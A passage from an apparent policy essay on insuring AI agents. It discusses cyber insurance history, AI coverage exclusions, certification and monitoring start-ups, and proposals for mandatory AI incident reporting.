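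Schwarcz and Wolff read the history of cyber insurance differently. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, and most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry rather than its security. A firm could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers.

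The two accounts are partly compatible. An insurer can make a simple precaution common by refusing to cover firms without it, even if its premiums do not reward good security overall. For agents, it could require a separate account, a spending cap or a backup that the agent cannot reach. Checking whether reviewers read the cases they approve would be much harder. Requiring the usual cyber controls may also not be enough. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that these controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, though Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to insurers.

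There is little evidence yet that AI insurance has made agents safer. ElevenLabs went through AIUC's tests and got a policy, which shows that at least one vendor will accept outside testing to get cover. But nobody has published a comparison of failure rates before and after certification, or between insured and uninsured firms. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor its clients' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This could solve the verification problem, because the insurer would see what each agent does, but the company is too new to have a useful claims record.

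For now, more insurers are removing cover than setting conditions for it. CSIS argues that this could stop firms from using AI, since many treat an activity they cannot insure as effectively prohibited. But an exclusion can deter only firms that notice it. Those firms have a strong reason to limit their agents, because they would bear the whole loss. Firms that miss it may carry on as before, and if a retailer with $500,000 in assets owes $2 million for kitchen fires, most of the fire victims' losses will go unpaid.

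Better records of failures would help insurers whichever account of cyber insurance is right. Insurers may avoid collecting detailed reports because plaintiffs could obtain the reports and use them against policyholders. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want regulators to require companies to report AI harms. CSIS recommends a national database modelled on one in US aviation, where pilots report near misses in return for confidentiality and some protection from penalties. CSIS would also require firms to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, the incidents they have the most reason to hide.
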